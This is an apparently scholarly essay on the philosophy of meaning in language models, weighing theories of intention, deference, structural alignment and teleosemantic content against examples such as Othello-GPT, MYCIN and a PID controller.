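The main example for the first premise is a woman called Sita who says "A bat is stuck in the window." She thinks the object she sees there is the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and naturally assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said was false. If so, her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about, even though her listeners had good reason to think she meant the other kind.

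Ambiguous nouns are the most obvious case, but pronouns and adjectives can also leave open what a sentence says. In "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses", either woman could be wearing the glasses, and the glasses could belong to either. "Malik is quite tall" is true of a boy of 130 cm if the speaker is comparing him with other five-year-olds, and false if the speaker is comparing him with people in general. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that the speaker's intention decides what each sentence says, and that without that intention there is no fact about what it says.

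These examples show that a speaker's intention can determine which existing English meaning a sentence has, but not that the meanings disappear without an intention. If a machine printed "A bat is stuck in the window" with no intention, we might call the sentence ambiguous, but it would still be about one of two kinds of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore add a more general argument. Marks have no meaning by themselves, and people could use the same marks in infinitely many possible languages. Something must connect a particular use of them to one language's conventions, and they think only the speaker's attitudes can. For example, "There is something in the boot" is about a car in Britain and footwear in Canada, so someone must be speaking one variety of English or the other for the sentence to have either meaning.

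But they also accept that a photocopy of *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's book about pesticides, is meaningful, although a photocopier intends nothing. They say the machine preserves the meaning Carson gave the words. This concession weakens the first premise, because it implies that a device without intentions can produce meaningful text if the text derives from the right people's intentions. The philosopher Harvey Lederman and the linguist Kyle Mahowald have suggested that language models resemble copiers in this respect, because a model copies individual words from meaningful text and arranges them in ways that depend on whether people could understand the result.

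Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagine a language, English*, with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If the training text had the same statistics in both languages, a model would learn exactly the same weights from either one. They argue that a model therefore responds to the statistics of text and not to what people could take it to mean.

### What would count as an intention?

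Hattiangadi and Schoubye require only a minimal intention. Sita has it if a thought containing her concept of the flying animal leads her to say "bat", even if she isn't thinking about English or her audience. They give several reasons to think that language models lack even this. The program that splits text into tokens goes by how often sequences of letters occur, not by units of meaning, and it assigns "bat" the same number whether the text is about caves or cricket. Training rewards a model only for predicting tokens, so if a model intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. The same design could learn from protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it records that its vectors stand for words.

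The point about "bat" holds only at the start of the process. Once attention has brought in the neighbouring words, "bat" in a sentence about caves has a different vector from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Researchers could test whether these differences matter by swapping the two vectors and checking whether the model then mentions wings or a handle. McCoy and colleagues' experiment with the polite economists was a test of this kind. If such a vector were about the flying animal, and caused the model to print "bat", it would meet Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own description of an implicit intention. They reply that any set of vectors has infinitely many interpretations, but the same is true of the neural activity in Sita's brain. Their second premise therefore depends on what makes an internal state about something, and the way a model divides up text cannot settle that.

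They have a better argument, based on the randomness usually involved in choosing a model's next token. Sita can word her answer in several ways, but all of them express the same belief. A model may answer yes to a question on one run and no on the next, which makes it hard to say which answer it meant. The argument is much weaker for questions that a model answers the same way every time.

If a chatbot's outputs mean nothing, we need to explain why they are useful. Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal and can fly. According to Hattiangadi and Schoubye, there is no fact about whether "bat" in the reply refers to the animal or the sports equipment. The reader treats the reply as though a competent English speaker had written it, and picks the animal because that reading is informative and fits the question. Hattiangadi and Schoubye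 call the result "ersatz meaning". Someone could interpret an ant's trail in the sand the same way while knowing that the ant said nothing.

Readers do interpret a model's text generously, but that does not explain why its replies, read as ordinary English, are very often true. A reader who interpreted ants' trails just as generously would not learn any zoology. The obvious explanation for a model's true replies about bats, for example, is that people who knew about bats wrote the text it learned from.

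### Borrowing a name

People who never met Aristotle and know hardly anything about him can still refer to him. On a view that goes back to the philosopher Saul Kripke, they can do so because they got the name from other people, in a chain of speakers that leads back to Aristotle. Using a word with whatever reference it has in one's community is called deference. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) applies this idea to language models.

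In their example, Luke's only belief about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano is that he proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Kurt Gödel actually proved this. When Luke repeats the claim, he says something false about Peano rather than something true about Gödel. Luke's word refers to Peano because of the history of the name, not because Luke is acquainted with Peano or knows anything about him.

Mandelkern and Linzen use this to answer the objection that a language model has access only to form. They agree that connections between words cannot fix what the words refer to. They cite Twin Earth, an imaginary planet where people draw the same inferences with the word "water" as we do, but the word refers to the different liquid in their rivers. However, the words in a model's training text have particular histories, and people's uses of "Peano" trace back to Peano. On this view, the question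 is whether language models belong to the community that uses the name.

Twin Earth also helps answer the objection about English*. A model would have the same weights after learning either language. Similarly, a person on Earth and a duplicate on Twin Earth would have the same internal states, yet their words would refer to different liquids. Identical weights therefore do not show that the two models' outputs would mean the same thing, or that they would mean nothing.

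Kripke thought that borrowing a name required an intention. If someone hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark, their use of it no longer refers to the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention cannot be very demanding. Luke intends to speak truly, and so to talk about whoever proved the theorem, but he still refers to Peano. At most, he needs a general intention to speak as his community does. They see no clear argument that language models can have such an intention, or that they can't.

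Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that deference does not require knowledge, but they deny that a general intention to use words as others do would be enough, because it would not determine whether a speaker means the animal or the club by "bat". This is right about "bat", but the objection does not apply to "Peano" unless the context contains more than one person the name could refer to. For names with only one candidate, their case depends on the claim that models cannot have even an implicit intention to go on using a name as others do.

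The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever leave intention out of their account and propose that a name in an AI system refers to the main causal source of the information the system received about it in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that millions of people are called Muhammad. If a famous boxer is the main source of a model's vector for the name, then the name refers to the boxer even when the model gives another Muhammad his credit score. A defender could assign a source to the name as used in a particular context, so that the source in this example would be the customer's own file. But most things with a main causal source, such as a footprint in the sand, represent nothing.

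### What membership would take

Exposure to a community's language cannot be enough to join it. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, describes a model that has learned nothing from its training text except that a capital letter often follows a full stop. It has the same causal connection to the people who wrote the text as a better model does, but it would be odd to say that it refers to anything. He also imagines two models that both correctly complete "Benny slams the" with "door". One relies on the link between slamming and doors, and the other on a chance association between Benny and doors. If only the causal history counts, we have no more reason to say that one understands the sentence than that the other does.

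Membership therefore requires some success in learning how the community uses a word. Søgaard discusses three conditions that the philosopher Patrick Butlin has proposed for sharing a concept. The system must be disposed to follow experts, so that it stops applying the concept to things once it learns that experts do not. It must treat different uses of the word as about the same thing without having to work this out each time. And its use of the concept must vary with the facts about the thing. Butlin thought that chatbots could meet these conditions because they learn from the people they talk to. Søgaard answers that ordinary language models seem to meet them too, if the people who wrote their training text count as experts.

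A language model would be an unusual member of a linguistic community. In training, it learns from whatever its text contains, whether or not experts wrote it. A person who learns from a biologist that whales are not fish will still know it next week, but a correction given to a model after training may last no longer than the conversation, because the model's weights stay as they were unless somebody changes them. These differences don't obviously exclude the model from the community, since a person with severe memory loss can also accept a correction, forget it by the evening and still refer to whales.

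### Using meaning that people have supplied

A critic can accept almost all of this history and still deny that language models have solved the symbol grounding problem. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that the models get round the problem by using text whose meaning people have already supplied. (Luciano Floridi is also one of the two philosophers who proposed the zero semantical commitment condition.)

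They compare two routes from a question to a set of claims about the world. On the human route, someone with a question consults what people have written and interprets it. On the model route, the person types a prompt, a program converts it into tokens, the model produces more tokens, and the person interprets those. The two routes end in sets of claims, P_human and P_AI, which can be compared. The model's answer is sound if

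P_AI ⊆ P_human

Every claim in the model's answer must be one that a well-informed person could have reached by the human route. A hallucination is a claim that is in P_AI but not in P_human.

Their example is a question about the main inputs to photosynthesis. The human set is {light, carbon dioxide, water}. An answer of {light, carbon dioxide} is sound even though it leaves out water, because both members are in the human set. An answer of {light, carbon dioxide, soil} is unsound because soil is not in the human set. A refusal to answer always counts as sound, because the model's set is then empty and the empty set is a subset of every set.

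The mathematics also shows how ambiguity can reduce the number of sound answers. Suppose that two people ask which number to dial in an emergency, one in Britain, where the human set is {999, 112}, and one in Germany, where it is {112, 110}. If their prompts are identical, the only answer sound for both is the intersection, {112}.

Soundness is different from truth. A model can be sound while repeating an error in what people have written on a subject, and it can give a correct answer that is unsound. For example, a user got the customer service chatbot of the payments company Klarna to explain how to write a piece of computer code. The explanation was right, but Floridi and colleagues count it as a failure because the company's documents did not support it.

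The comparison of sets measures how reliable an answer is, but it does not by itself show grounding, since a printed encyclopedia could pass it. Floridi and colleagues base their argument about grounding on a link that appears only on the human side of their diagram, running from people directly to the world through experience. People who wrote that snow is white had generally seen snow. A model learns only that people write "snow is white" in certain contexts, and a person again has to read its output as a claim. Even if some of a model's internal states do track things in the world, as Coelho Mollo and Millière argue, Floridi and colleagues say that they do so only through people who had already made the connection, so the model inherits the results of grounding but cannot ground anything itself.

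This is an accurate account of where the information comes from, but people learned much of what they know in the same way. The paper's own description of how people learn that Paris is the capital of France includes looking at maps and reading documents as well as visiting the city. Having seen other cities may help a reader understand what a capital is, but it does not give the reader a separate connection to Paris. For names, inheriting the reference from other people seems to be enough, because nobody now alive can refer to Aristotle in any other way.

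Floridi and colleagues also set a stricter standard for belonging to a community. Someone who asserts that snow is white can be asked for reasons and is responsible for the claim. Language models can give reasons on request, but when Air Canada's chatbot invented a policy on refunds for bereaved passengers, the airline was liable for the mistake. The case illustrates how far chatbots are from full membership in a community. It is less relevant to reference, since small children use words for dogs and cups long before anyone holds them responsible for what they assert.

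### Matching words without a dictionary

In the arguments so far, text connects words to the world through the people who wrote it. Another argument starts from the pattern of similarities between words. Suppose a model trained on English gives "dog" and "cat" a similarity of 0.8, "dog" and "truck" 0.3, and "cat" and "truck" 0.1. A model trained on a language we don't know gives the words Y and Z a similarity of 0.8, X and Z 0.3, and X and Y 0.1. Without a dictionary, we can work out that Z probably means "dog", Y "cat" and X "truck", because only this pairing makes the two patterns match.

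Researchers have matched whole vocabularies across languages without starting from a human dictionary. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (Ramidi and Scharp, 2026) reviews the results. In one method, a program learns to transform the vectors of one language so that a second program cannot distinguish them from the vectors of the other. The first program then uses the closest pairs of words as a provisional dictionary to improve the transformation. For common pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish, the resulting word-for-word translations match or beat those of methods that started with a human dictionary. Another method works even for English and Finnish, which are not related.

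The same approach can connect words with pictures. In one study, a program had to match two new words to two new pictures, using only their similarities to words and pictures it had already paired. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known pairs and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing. In another study, a program with no known pairs sorted a standard collection of photographs into ten named categories with 51.1% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing.

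This last result bears on another of Bender and Koller's thought experiments, in which a system learns from a large amount of English and a large number of unconnected photographs. They wrote that asking it how many dogs in a picture were jumping would be ridiculous, because the training data lacked the necessary information. Much of that information now appears to be there. They also conceded that translation learned without matched texts would seem to contradict their conclusion if it became as accurate as ordinary machine translation. The results for single words partly meet that condition, although translating whole sentences is harder. Bender and Koller also allowed for a different conclusion, that accurate translation does not require understanding.

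Søgaard argues from these results that language models learn something about reference. People can extract a bilingual dictionary from the models without labels, which Søgaard says would be impossible if the models had learned only syntax or only which sentences follow from which. Ramidi and Scharp quote Søgaard's earlier explanation that words occurring together tend to refer to things that occur together. For example, people who write about a hiking trip mention mountains and trails because hikers come across both. Text therefore reflects some of the order of things in the world, and it does so in similar ways across languages.

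The explanation is plausible, and it means that the vectors carry information about the world as well as about grammar. But that is not enough to establish reference. The matching procedure uses only the relations between words within each language. If those relations are similar enough, it will succeed whether or not either set of words refers to anything.

### Does a matching pattern fix what a word is about?

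Ramidi and Scharp themselves give a clear counterexample, though they use it against a different view, that aligned representations reveal the fundamental structure of reality. The English and Portuguese words for "dragon" occupy almost the same position in their languages, close to the words for "serpent" and "monster", so a program can match them easily even though there are no dragons for either word to refer to. Twin Earth poses a worse problem, because its people talk about water just as we do. A program would match their word to ours with high confidence, although the two words refer to different substances.

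The mathematician Max Newman raised an older objection in 1928, that having a certain structure is a very weak condition. Any seven pebbles can have the structure of the days of the week, if we pair each pebble with a day and say that one pebble "follows" another whenever its day does. Søgaard answers that language models do not allow this freedom, because the measure of similarity between vectors is fixed beforehand. A match between two sets of vectors is therefore a real discovery. This reply works against Newman's objection, since an attempt to match arbitrary sets blindly would usually fail. But even a nontrivial match holds equally in both directions, so it does not show that one set is about the other. German and English words match each other, for example, but "Hund" is about dogs, not the word "dog".

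Hattiangadi and Schoubye raise a similar objection about the word "and", even if its meaning lies only in inferences that a language model could learn from text. An electronic switch that turns on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, but it may only control a lamp. The structure becomes the meaning of "and" only when what it connects are already claims that can be true or false.

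It is also unclear where the matches come from. Ramidi and Scharp warn that similar training methods may arrange vectors in similar ways, and that some common measures of alignment overstate it. People also choose what to write about and photograph, so the shared pattern may reflect human interests as much as the world.

Søgaard claims only "weak" reference for the matching results, by which he means a connection to some other representation of the world, such as a set of images. "Strong" reference would be a connection to the world itself. In Coelho Mollo and Millière's terms, weak reference is closer to relational or sensorimotor grounding than to referential grounding.

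Ramidi and Scharp argue that the octopus could get further if it had a camera. It could build a set of vectors from pictures, search for the transformation that best fits the islanders' words, and so work out what many of the words refer to. It could even form an image of a coconut without having seen one. This is a good answer to Bender and Koller's claim that the octopus would need the islanders' own experience or access to their intentions. It is also a concession, because text supplies most of what the octopus needs but not the pictures, and a system with text alone has no camera to provide them.

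Ramidi and Scharp suggest that a model's words are grounded, even without a camera, if they occur in the right patterns and those patterns were caused in the right way, through people's experience of the world. Their proposal combines these patterns with the sort of history that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. As with Fodor's "right way", the main difficulty is saying which causes are the right ones.

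Søgaard also combines the two. He thinks that a model's internal pattern can largely determine what colour words refer to, because colours are similar to one another in many distinct ways, whereas proper names depend more on the chain of people who used them. This division is sensible, because if two villagers had the same name and similar lives, their names would have nearly the same position among the model's other words, and only the history behind each use of the name could determine which villager a sentence was about.

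## What would make an internal state be about something?

The word "Peano" can get its reference from the people who used it before, but nobody had used the activity pattern that separates "mine" from "yours" in Othello-GPT before training produced it. If that pattern is about the discs on a board, something other than prior use must make it so. Philosophers have worked on the same question about brains for decades, since nobody assigned meanings to nerve cells either. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect a good theory for neural networks to separate content from mere correlation, explain how a state can be wrong, identify which states have the content, and help predict what happens when researchers change them.

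The usual test case is a frog. Certain cells in its visual system become active when something small and dark moves across its view, and the frog then shoots out its tongue. In a pond, the object is usually a fly, but the frog snaps just as readily at a pellet that an experimenter tosses past it. Most people would say that the frog mistook the pellet for food. A theory of content has to explain what makes this a mistake, without relying on anyone's opinion about what the frog meant.

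### Why information is not enough

In 1981 the philosopher Fred Dretske proposed to build meaning out of information. On his definition, a state r carries the information that something is F if

P(F | r) = 1, while P(F) < 1 without r.

Smoke carries the information that there is a fire if smoke never occurs without fire. This relation holds whether or not anybody sees the smoke, so it looks like a good starting point for explaining how there could be meaning without an interpreter.

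But every effect carries some information about its causes, so most theorists add that the system must use the state for the information it carries. The frog meets this condition, since the active cells control its tongue. The condition still doesn't explain how the frog can be mistaken. Pellets also set the cells off, so the cells' activity guarantees only that a fly or a pellet is present, which is true when a pellet goes past. We have to add anything else that triggers the cells to the list of things they carry information about, so the frog is never wrong.

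Asking for a strong correlation instead of certainty does not help. Coelho Mollo and Millière mention animals that have to detect predators. Missing one can be fatal, while a false alarm does little harm, so an animal may do best with a detector that often goes off when no predator is there. Its alarm state may correlate better with rustling leaves than with predators, but we would still say that it is about predators and is often wrong. If we count only what triggers a state in normal conditions, we have to say which conditions are normal, which is hard without already knowing what the state is supposed to detect. Dretske's later theory added that a state must have acquired the function of carrying its information.

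### What the state is for

Something that has a function can fail to perform it. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe the selected-effects theory of function as the dominant view in the philosophy of biology. On this theory, a trait's function is what earlier instances of the trait did that explains why it still exists. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but animals still have hearts because of the pumping, so pumping is the function. A heart that stops has failed at its function, regardless of what anyone thinks about hearts.

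Teleosemantics applies this idea to content. A state represents F if it has the function of carrying information about F and the system uses it for that reason. Frogs have their fly-detecting cells because those cells helped earlier frogs catch flies. When a pellet sets the cells off, they fail to do what they were selected for, as a failing heart does. Selection can also happen within one lifetime, if learning strengthens a state because of what the state did.

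Teleosemantic theorists disagree about what the frog's state represents. Ruth Millikan looks at the parts of the frog that use the state. The tongue and stomach do the frog no good unless they get food, so on her view the state is about food, and it misrepresents the pellet. Karen Neander looks at what the cells can respond to. They can detect small, dark, moving things but not nourishment, so on her view they represent small, dark, moving things. They therefore represent the pellet correctly, even though the frog has swallowed something useless, and would be wrong only if they became active with no such thing in view.

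Nicholas Shea asks what stabilised the frog's habit of snapping at little black things. As Williams (2025) explains in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, the habit survived because those things were usually flies, or at least nutritious, not because they were little and black. Snapping at a pellet is therefore unsuccessful.

A biologist doesn't have to settle this disagreement, because Neander's description is useful for explaining how the frog sees and Millikan's for explaining how it survives. But whether a language model's states are about the world at all depends on which account is right.

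### Maps and inferences

Other philosophers start from resemblance. A set of states corresponds structurally to a set of things if we can pair each state with a thing so that the relations among the states match those among the things. For example, rats have "place cells", each of which is most active in one location. Cells for neighbouring places tend to excite each other strongly, so the pattern of connections corresponds to the layout of the rat's surroundings. According to some models of route planning, a rat uses this network to find a short route before it sets off. If two cells were strongly connected although a wall separated their places, the rat might plan a route through the wall.

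The frog also has a map of this kind, since neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring directions, which helps it aim. But a pellet has a direction just as a fly does, so the map can explain how the frog might aim badly but not why aiming at a pellet is a mistake.

Correspondences are also cheap. Williams imagines that distances between patterns of activity in a frog's brain match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy, purely by chance. The frog's brain does not represent asteroids, because nothing the frog does depends on them. Williams therefore requires the system to exploit the correspondence, which takes two things:

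- **Causal sensitivity.** Later processing must respond to the relation between the internal states. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and the hues might match something outside, but nothing in the brain reacts to them.
- **Success relevance.** How well the system does at its task must depend on how closely the internal structure matches the external one.

Both conditions are reasonable, but the second relies on a standard of success that the correspondence doesn't supply.

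Theories based on inference have a similar problem. On these theories, a state's content depends on which states lead to it and which it leads to. The frog's state leads to a tongue movement and not to conclusions such as "it is alive", so on a strict version it has little or no content. A broader version also counts links to perception and action. But the frog regularly snaps at pellets, so if its whole pattern of behaviour fixes the content, snapping at a pellet can't be a mistake. We would need to separate the steps the frog ought to take from the ones it merely takes. One way is to appeal to the history of selection, as Coelho Mollo and Millière do.

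### The argument for language models

In the final version of their paper, published in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière combine information with function. We can set out their argument in steps:

1. An internal state is about something in the world if it carries information about that thing and has a history of selection that gave it the function of carrying that information.
2. Some states in language models carry information about the world, because the world shaped what people wrote.
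3. Training selects some of these states because they carry that information.
4. Therefore some states in language models are about things in the world, whether or not anyone interprets them.

They add that when such a state helps to cause an output, the output has a meaning of its own too.

The second step is fairly secure, since people too learn about many things only from others. Language even copies some of the world's order, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened. For Williams, one difficulty is that people constantly write about absent, future and imaginary things, so the word "coconut" is poor evidence that there is a coconut nearby. But text can carry more general information. If Poland's capital were a different city, people would have written different sentences, and training would have produced different weights. In this sense, a model's weights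 can carry information about Poland even if a single mention of Warsaw is poor evidence of where the writer was.

The third step is much harder because a language model's immediate function is to predict the next token, and whether it succeeds depends only on the text. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this prediction the model's proximate function and argue that it can serve an ultimate function that involves the world, such as giving a true answer. They propose two ways training could produce such an ultimate function, with different evidence for each.

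### Fine-tuning for accuracy

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate the first route with a simplified case. People compare pairs of a chatbot's answers and choose the one with more truth and fewer falsehoods. An algorithm then adjusts the model's weights to make the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so, while keeping the model close to its original behaviour.

Suppose the model sometimes names Sydney as Australia's capital, because people write about Sydney more often, and sometimes Canberra. If the judges know the answer, training strengthens the internal states that lead to "Canberra". A state that tracks which city is a country's capital would help with many such questions, so training would keep it because of the information it carries. The state would then fail at its function whenever the model said "Sydney", however common that mistake is in ordinary text. The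 model doesn't have to be very accurate, since a state can have a function that it often fails to perform.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod finds it odd that a procedure as marginal as fine-tuning should make the difference between having content and lacking it, because models can already do most of what impresses us before they are fine-tuned. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive behaviour and content are separate matters. Simple animals have states with content but do nothing remarkable, and a complicated system might produce remarkable outputs without having any such states. This answers the objection as Grindrod put it, but the argument's scope is still narrow because fine-tuning can only give functions to the states it affects. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that this may cover only subjects on which the judges stressed accuracy.

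The judges may also approve answers that are false. If they all believe that Sydney is Australia's capital, training will strengthen whatever leads to "Sydney". A defender can say that the judges usually approve true answers because they have checked them, so truth still explains, through the judges, why the state survived. But the frog's history makes a stronger case, because a pellet never fed a frog, however much it looked like a fly, whereas a convincing falsehood can earn a model as much approval as the truth. The parallel would be closer if the result didn't depend on opinion, for example if engineers trained a model to write programs and ran each one to see whether it worked.

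### Text prediction alone

The second route needs no judges. There are far more ways of describing a situation than there are situations. For example, a newspaper could report in hundreds of different sentences that the home team is ahead. A model could memorise which words tend to follow each sentence, but keeping track of the score would help it predict those words with fewer weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that training a model to predict text is mathematically equivalent to training it to compress text. They argue that the most efficient compression of text from a well-structured source follows the structure of the causes that produced the text, so training should favour states that track those causes.

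Their main example is Othello-GPT, because changing its internal board state changes its moves in the way it should. They present this argument more tentatively than the first and restrict it to narrow domains like games, where fixed rules determine what counts as correct.

The restriction also weakens the example. In Othello, the list of moves completely determines the board, so a state that tracks the board always tracks a complicated pattern in the list too. The version of the network that did best learned from computer-generated games of random moves, so there were no physical discs for its states to be about. We can say that its states represent positions in the game, which is an achievement, but the difference between text and world matters least in this kind of case.

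Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a model can acquire world-involving tasks while it is running. In one experiment, researchers showed models a few colour words, each with its coordinates in a numerical colour scheme, and asked for the coordinates of other colours. The right answers depend on the colours themselves. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that working out the task from the examples selects patterns of activity that help to solve it. This is a loose use of "selection", because the model's weights stay the same and no pattern is kept from earlier attempts.

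They are more skeptical that CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, represents things in the world, because its training created no obvious pressure to track anything beyond what the matching required. But the same is true of Othello-GPT, which was trained only to predict moves. If tracking the board is an efficient way to predict moves, tracking dogs could be an efficient way to match pictures of dogs with sentences about them. It is hard to see why the argument from efficiency should apply to only one of the models.

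### Is it about Warsaw or about "Warsaw"?

Outside games, text and world can disagree, and then we have to ask which of them a state is about. Williams discusses an experiment by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, who asked language models "What is the capital of Poland?" after an example about France. At a certain layer, the model was on course to output "Poland". It then added a particular vector to its activations, and the output became "Warsaw". When the researchers added the same vector in other contexts, it turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". Often the intervention only moved the right city up the list of likely outputs, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. Still, it suggests that some models respond to a consistent relation between the vectors for countries and capitals, which is Williams's first condition.

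But the relation could match either the political facts about which city is the capital of which country or the statistical facts about which names people write together. To separate the two, Williams supposes that Poland officially moves its capital to Kraków, but hardly anyone hears about it and nobody retrains the model. The model still answers "Warsaw", so it fails if its task is to name capitals but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write, because most people still write "Warsaw".

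Williams decides which task a model has by looking at what stabilised its behaviour, as Shea does with the frog. In pretraining, the weights changed only in response to the difference between the predicted token and the actual one. If the most likely continuation of a sentence was false, training did nothing to discourage it. A model with only this training therefore has the task of predicting text, and "Warsaw" still counts as a success. Fine-tuning with human feedback does discourage false answers for being false, so for a chatbot "Warsaw" is an error. Williams largely agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about this.

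A model's overall task does not determine what each of its internal states is about. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. The model might first represent the correct capital and then replace it with a likely mistake, in which case a state about the world would serve a task that concerns only text. It could equally produce the mistake from word patterns alone.

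Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model's vectors represent the real capitals or only word statistics. Researchers could alter the arrangement of vectors at one layer to match the real capitals more closely, then to match the word statistics more closely, and compare the effects on performance. The test requires the two structures to differ, and they probably do, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". Better performance would mean more probable text for a model with only pretraining, and truer answers for a chatbot.

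The proposal is sensible, but the result may depend largely on what is measured. If a layer affects a chatbot's answers at all, bringing it closer to the real capitals will probably make the answers truer, and so favour the view that the layer is about the world rather than word statistics. The most informative result would be if a model trained only to predict text improved its predictions more when researchers moved the layer towards the real capitals than when they moved it towards the word statistics.

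The closest study is by Chen and colleagues, who trained a probe to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two models trained without human feedback. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the city's true position. Pushing them away made the models much worse at naming the city's country, while pushing them closer helped only a little. So the models seem to use something that corresponds to geography. Williams notes that Chen and colleagues scored the answers against the facts, though the models had learned only to predict text, and that they did not test any rival structure based on word patterns.

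Coelho Mollo and Millière regard worries about whether content is fully determinate as misguided, because they see theories of content as scientific explanations rather than metaphysics. That is a fair attitude to the frog, where it matters little whether we say its internal state represents a fly or a small dark thing. For a language model, the corresponding choice is between text and what the text describes, and it matters a great deal. Bender and Koller could accept that a model has states about patterns in text, since they claimed it has nothing more.

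The comparison with the frog counts against the second route in particular. Frogs survived by catching food, whatever it looked like, but a model lowers its pretraining error by predicting the next token in the text, even if the text is false. If everyone had always written that Kraków was Poland's capital, training would have strengthened "Kraków". The case for content about the world is therefore much better for models fine-tuned for accuracy, except in domains where the text cannot disagree with the facts.

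### More than a hook

All these arguments treat reference as a link between one state and one thing. Rhee (2026) objects to this picture in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe representations as "hooking onto" things, and Rhee thinks the metaphor suggests a line from an isolated word to an isolated object. In conversation, we judge that people are referring to Paris because they can answer questions about it, accept corrections, and tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee calls the structure behind such abilities a referential profile. It includes descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and ways of correcting mistakes, which together allow an expression to refer to its subject.

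A language model has no memories or perceptions of Paris, but people's memories and perceptions of the city have left traces in language. Rhee argues that training turns these traces into numerical relations spread over many weights, and that the context of a sentence then brings out the relevant ones. The resulting reference is derivative because it comes from what people did and said. The proposal fills a gap in the causal accounts, which trace a name back through earlier speakers but don't explain how a model selects the right Paris mid-sentence.

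The profile is less helpful in cases of error. Luke's only belief about Peano was that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, so Luke's profile fitted Gödel better, yet Luke was talking about Peano. Rhee accepts that chains of earlier use connect words to their referents. So the profile explains how a speaker or a model uses a name well, but the chain, or some other history, still has to determine whom the name refers to.

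### A rule, a thermostat and a board

Coelho Mollo and Millière's conditions apply to any system, so we can use them to compare a state that training produced with states that people designed.

| | MYCIN's tetracycline rule | Thermostat's metal strip | Othello-GPT's board state |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What information does it carry?** | That the drug harms young children, by way of the physicians who knew this | The temperature of the room, directly | The position in the game, by way of the list of moves |
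| **Why is it there?** | Developers wrote it in because they accepted what it said | A manufacturer fitted it because it bends with temperature | Training strengthened the weights behind it because they improved predictions |
| **Did anyone decide what it would stand for?** | Yes, before it was in the program | Yes, before it was in the device | No, and researchers had to discover it |
| **What counts as an error?** | Advice that a physician would reject | A room that is not at the temperature someone wants | A position that the moves rule out |

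All three carry information, and that information is part of why each is there, so on a loose reading all three would qualify. They differ in how the information brought the state about. MYCIN's developers understood the tetracycline rule before they typed it in, and included it because of what it meant to them. The thermostat's maker likewise knew what the strip would indicate. Dretske thought that instruments such as fuel gauges have only the functions that people assign to them, and the strip is one of these instruments. The people who trained Othello-GPT chose its task and its measure of error, but nobody chose a state to stand for "mine". The state's effect on the predictions was enough to preserve it without anyone knowing what it stood for.

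MYCIN also did not correct its rules from its own results, so every change depended on a person's understanding of the rule. If a rule had led to advice that harmed a patient, the rule would have stayed the same until someone noticed, worked out what was wrong and rewrote it.

On this theory, whether a state has meaning of the system's own depends on the state's history, not on whether the system uses symbols or vectors. Suppose a program had generated thousands of random if-then rules and kept the ones that led to more patients recovering. The surviving rules would be made of symbols, but their history would resemble the board state's. Conversely, if an engineer set the weights of a small network by hand to detect horizontal lines, those weights would be hand-coded knowledge, just as a MYCIN rule is.

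Kryszak, who had asked about feedback between senses and bodies in a comment on the post by Coelho Mollo and Millière, also asked what distinguishes a language model from a PID controller. These controllers are common in industry. One that heats an oven compares the actual temperature with the target and sets the power according to

u = K₁e + K₂∫e dt + K₃(de/dt),

where e is the current gap, the integral adds up past gaps, and the last term measures how fast the gap is changing. Engineers tune the three constants until the oven behaves well. The controller's internal states guide successful behaviour, and people have adjusted them for that reason, so it seems to have as good a claim to content as a language model.

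One reply is that tuning does not create the controller's states. An engineer designed the signal for e to stand for the temperature gap, and tuning changes only how strongly the controller reacts to it. Training, by contrast, gave Othello-GPT states that were not in its original design. This reply would not exclude a controller that learned its own internal signals from scratch, but the theory's supporters should accept that those signals are about something. They already say that cells in the visual cortex represent edges without understanding them, and it is no stranger to say that a learned signal represents an oven's temperature.

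If we accept it, content becomes a fairly modest property. It also becomes less clear what we gain by speaking of content, since we can explain the controller completely by saying which voltage raises which other voltage. John Krakauer and William Ramsey make a similar point about neuroscience in a paper that Sprevak and Fallon summarise in *Intro to the Symposium*. They argue that explanations in terms of "causal mediators", states that simply stand between causes and effects, can often do as well as explanations in terms of representations, and that better evidence for representations would come from how higher-level computations use a state. The case for speaking of content is somewhat stronger for Othello-GPT than for the controller, because describing its vectors as standing for discs on squares let researchers predict how changing them would affect its moves, even for positions that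 no game could reach.

The word "representation" causes confusion because machine learning researchers often apply it to any internal vector that is useful for a task. Nina Poth and Annika Schuster argue that the concept used in AI differs fundamentally from the ones in cognitive science and the philosophy of scientific models. The concepts differ on whether a representation has content, whether it can misrepresent, and how a system uses it. A paper's title may therefore refer to a "learned representation" of dogs when its experiments show only that a probe can sort the vectors.

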